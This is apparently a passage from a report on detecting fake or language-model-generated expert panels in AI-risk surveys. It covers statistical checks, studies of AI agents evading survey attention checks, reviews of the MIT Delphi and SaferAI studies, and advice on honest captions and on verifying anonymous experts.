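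Individual-level data allow a better test. Suppose 30 experts rate ten harms from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and the chances of the four answers are 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, as in the earlier example of a randomly generated panel. A single answer then has a standard deviation of 0.9. If a program draws every answer separately, each simulated expert's average over the ten harms has a standard deviation of

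0.9 / √10 ≈ 0.28

Real people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the standard deviation of the averages is

0.9 × √(0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 0.55

In a panel of real experts, some would be consistently pessimistic across the ten harms and others consistently optimistic, whereas simple random draws would make every expert look moderate overall. A real panel could fail this test if the ten harms have little to do with one another, and a fake one could pass if a careful forger programmed in pessimistic and optimistic types.

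A reader can often recognize a language-model panel because its estimates agree too closely. But human experts can also agree exactly, as in SaferAI's malware workshop, where both remaining members of one group answered 38% for the hardest exercise.

Near-identical written reasons are suspicious too, but real people also use AI to write. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may not have been using AI. Two real experts who ask the same chatbot to tidy up their notes could easily submit similar paragraphs. Varied writing doesn't prove that a panel is real, because a forger can ask a model for 30 different writing styles.

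Suppose a sign appears in 90% of generated panels and 10% of human ones, and that one unlabelled panel in 20 is generated. Among panels that show the sign, the share that are generated is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

So even a fairly good sign would be wrong about two times out of three. It justifies asking for the records but not accusing anyone of fraud.

### How well AI respondents escape detection

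Survey researchers have a related problem because people can use AI agents to fill in online surveys for money. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the result shows only that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, not that agents can join a survey company's panel, build up a credible history and stay undetected. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction they draw is fair.

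Better tests catch most agents for now. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*) tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several kinds of AI agent. The five best included typing rhythm, instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and questions that AI answers suspiciously well. Commercial agents with simple instructions always failed at least one of the five, while only 2.4% of the people did. On seven online platforms, 6% to 41% of respondents failed at least one.

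The tests never detected one agent, whose designer knew all of them and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. In a risk assessment, though, someone who wanted to influence a regulator could easily afford $6.23 per fake expert.

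In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) asked 914 people and 12 language models 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, then trained a standard classifier to tell the human answers from the model answers. On models left out of its training, the classifier scored an average of 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.983 against Westwood's agent. Three questions worked about as well as all 11.

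The people in that study were online workers, and experts might be harder to classify. One question asks whether a large or a small hospital has more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. Many risk specialists know this problem from textbooks, so their answers may look more like a model's.

False alarms are also a problem for expert panels. If each real expert has a 2.4% chance of failing Zhang and colleagues' tests, there is a 52% chance that at least one expert on a panel of 30 fails.

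More importantly, all these tests do little for a reader who suspects the organiser, because an organiser who invented the panel can also invent its test results. The tests help honest organisers catch dishonest respondents.

### The checks applied to two studies

The MIT Delphi study does well on most of the checks. Saeri and colleagues give response figures, the month of each round, the full severity scale and the wording of both scenarios. Their data are public, and they disclose that they used language models to summarise comments, help with code and edit the manuscript.

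The strongest evidence that the panel was real is the number of people the paper names. It has 188 authors, many of whom were panellists, and it thanks 54 other participants by name. Most of the authors list an ORCID, a permanent identifier that links researchers to their work, so a sceptical reader could contact several of them to check. The affiliations also show that two authors work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study.

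The demographic tables have the kind of gaps that real respondents leave. Of the 272 experts, the table by region counts only 211 and the table by type of organisation only 227. A forger could imitate these gaps, but most would probably make the totals match.

The paper's account of its panel has some weaknesses. The team checked eligibility through screening questions, so it relied partly on what people said about themselves. The published reasons are excerpts that the team selected. The declarations cover funding and competing interests but don't mention ethics review, so a reader would have to ask about it. The form automatically filled in each person's answers from the previous round, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert had reconsidered it and kept it, or had simply clicked past it.

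SaferAI's study of AI-assisted cybercrime is a good example of an openly labelled language-model panel. Murray and colleagues say in the abstract that they used both human experts and "LLM-based simulated experts". They name the model and its version, describe the personas in an appendix and explain the steps of the prompt. One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the model's estimates of AI's effect. The team promised to release the prompts and code separately, and a reader would need both to repeat the exercise.

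The charts that compare people with the model label each group clearly. The chart of total risk in all nine scenarios does not, and its title and caption don't mention that a language model supplied most of the estimates. The text beside a similar chart describes its error bars as "capturing the uncertainty of experts". Readers of the whole report will understand where the numbers came from, but someone who sees only a copied chart could easily take them for human judgements.

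### A misleading caption and an honest one

Suppose an author generates 30 answers from the four probabilities used above, and 19 come out as high or critical. A misleading caption might read:

> **Expert survey: 63% rate the risk of AI-enabled cyberattack as high or critical.** Responses from 30 cybersecurity experts. 95% confidence interval: 46–81%.

The arithmetic is correct, but there was no survey and there were no experts. The interval makes things worse, because it suggests that the author sampled a larger population of specialists. An honest caption would be:

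> **This is a random example, not expert opinion.** A program drew 30 answers using probabilities that the author chose: 10% low, 30% moderate, 40% high and 20% critical. Nineteen of the answers were high or critical. None of the answers came from a person. The program ran only once, with seed 2026, and its code is in the appendix.

The honest version of the chart leaves out the interval, since the author already knows the true figure is 60%. Without the interval, the chart is much less interesting, which fairly reflects how little it shows. For a language-model panel, the caption should name the model and version, and say "five personas on one model" instead of "five experts". The image should also include the words "not expert opinion", in case someone copies it without the caption.

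### When experts need anonymity

Some experts have good reasons to stay anonymous. An AI company employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% could get into trouble at work, and might give a lower number if the employer could see it. Niederberger and colleagues say organisers of Delphi studies publish experts' names only in exceptional cases, so the absence of names is not evidence of fraud.

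A study can hide who gave which answer and still name the people who took part. Saeri and colleagues removed names from all the answers but named most of the panel, letting anyone who preferred it stay anonymous. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends the same approach, naming the experts who consent and describing their qualifications in an attachment.

Organisers may have a good reason to leave some columns out of the data they release, since people in small groups are easier to identify, but they should say which columns they left out. Only nine of MIT's experts worked at leading AI companies, so a row that gave a person's employer type, region and gender might identify them. AAPOR tells researchers to consider what AI tools could work out from data before releasing it.

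If the experts can't be named, an independent custodian, such as a university ethics office or an auditing firm with no stake in the result, can confirm that they exist. The organisers give the custodian the names in confidence. The custodian looks up each person's contact details itself, since a forger could supply fake email addresses. It then asks each person whether they took part and whether the recorded answers are theirs, and publishes how many people it contacted and how many confirmed. AAPOR's code already lists recontacting participants as one of the checks researchers can report.

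Contacting a random sample may be enough to catch large-scale fraud. If ten of 30 experts are invented, checking five at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only three are invented, the chance falls to 43%. Most expert panels are small, so the custodian might as well contact everyone.
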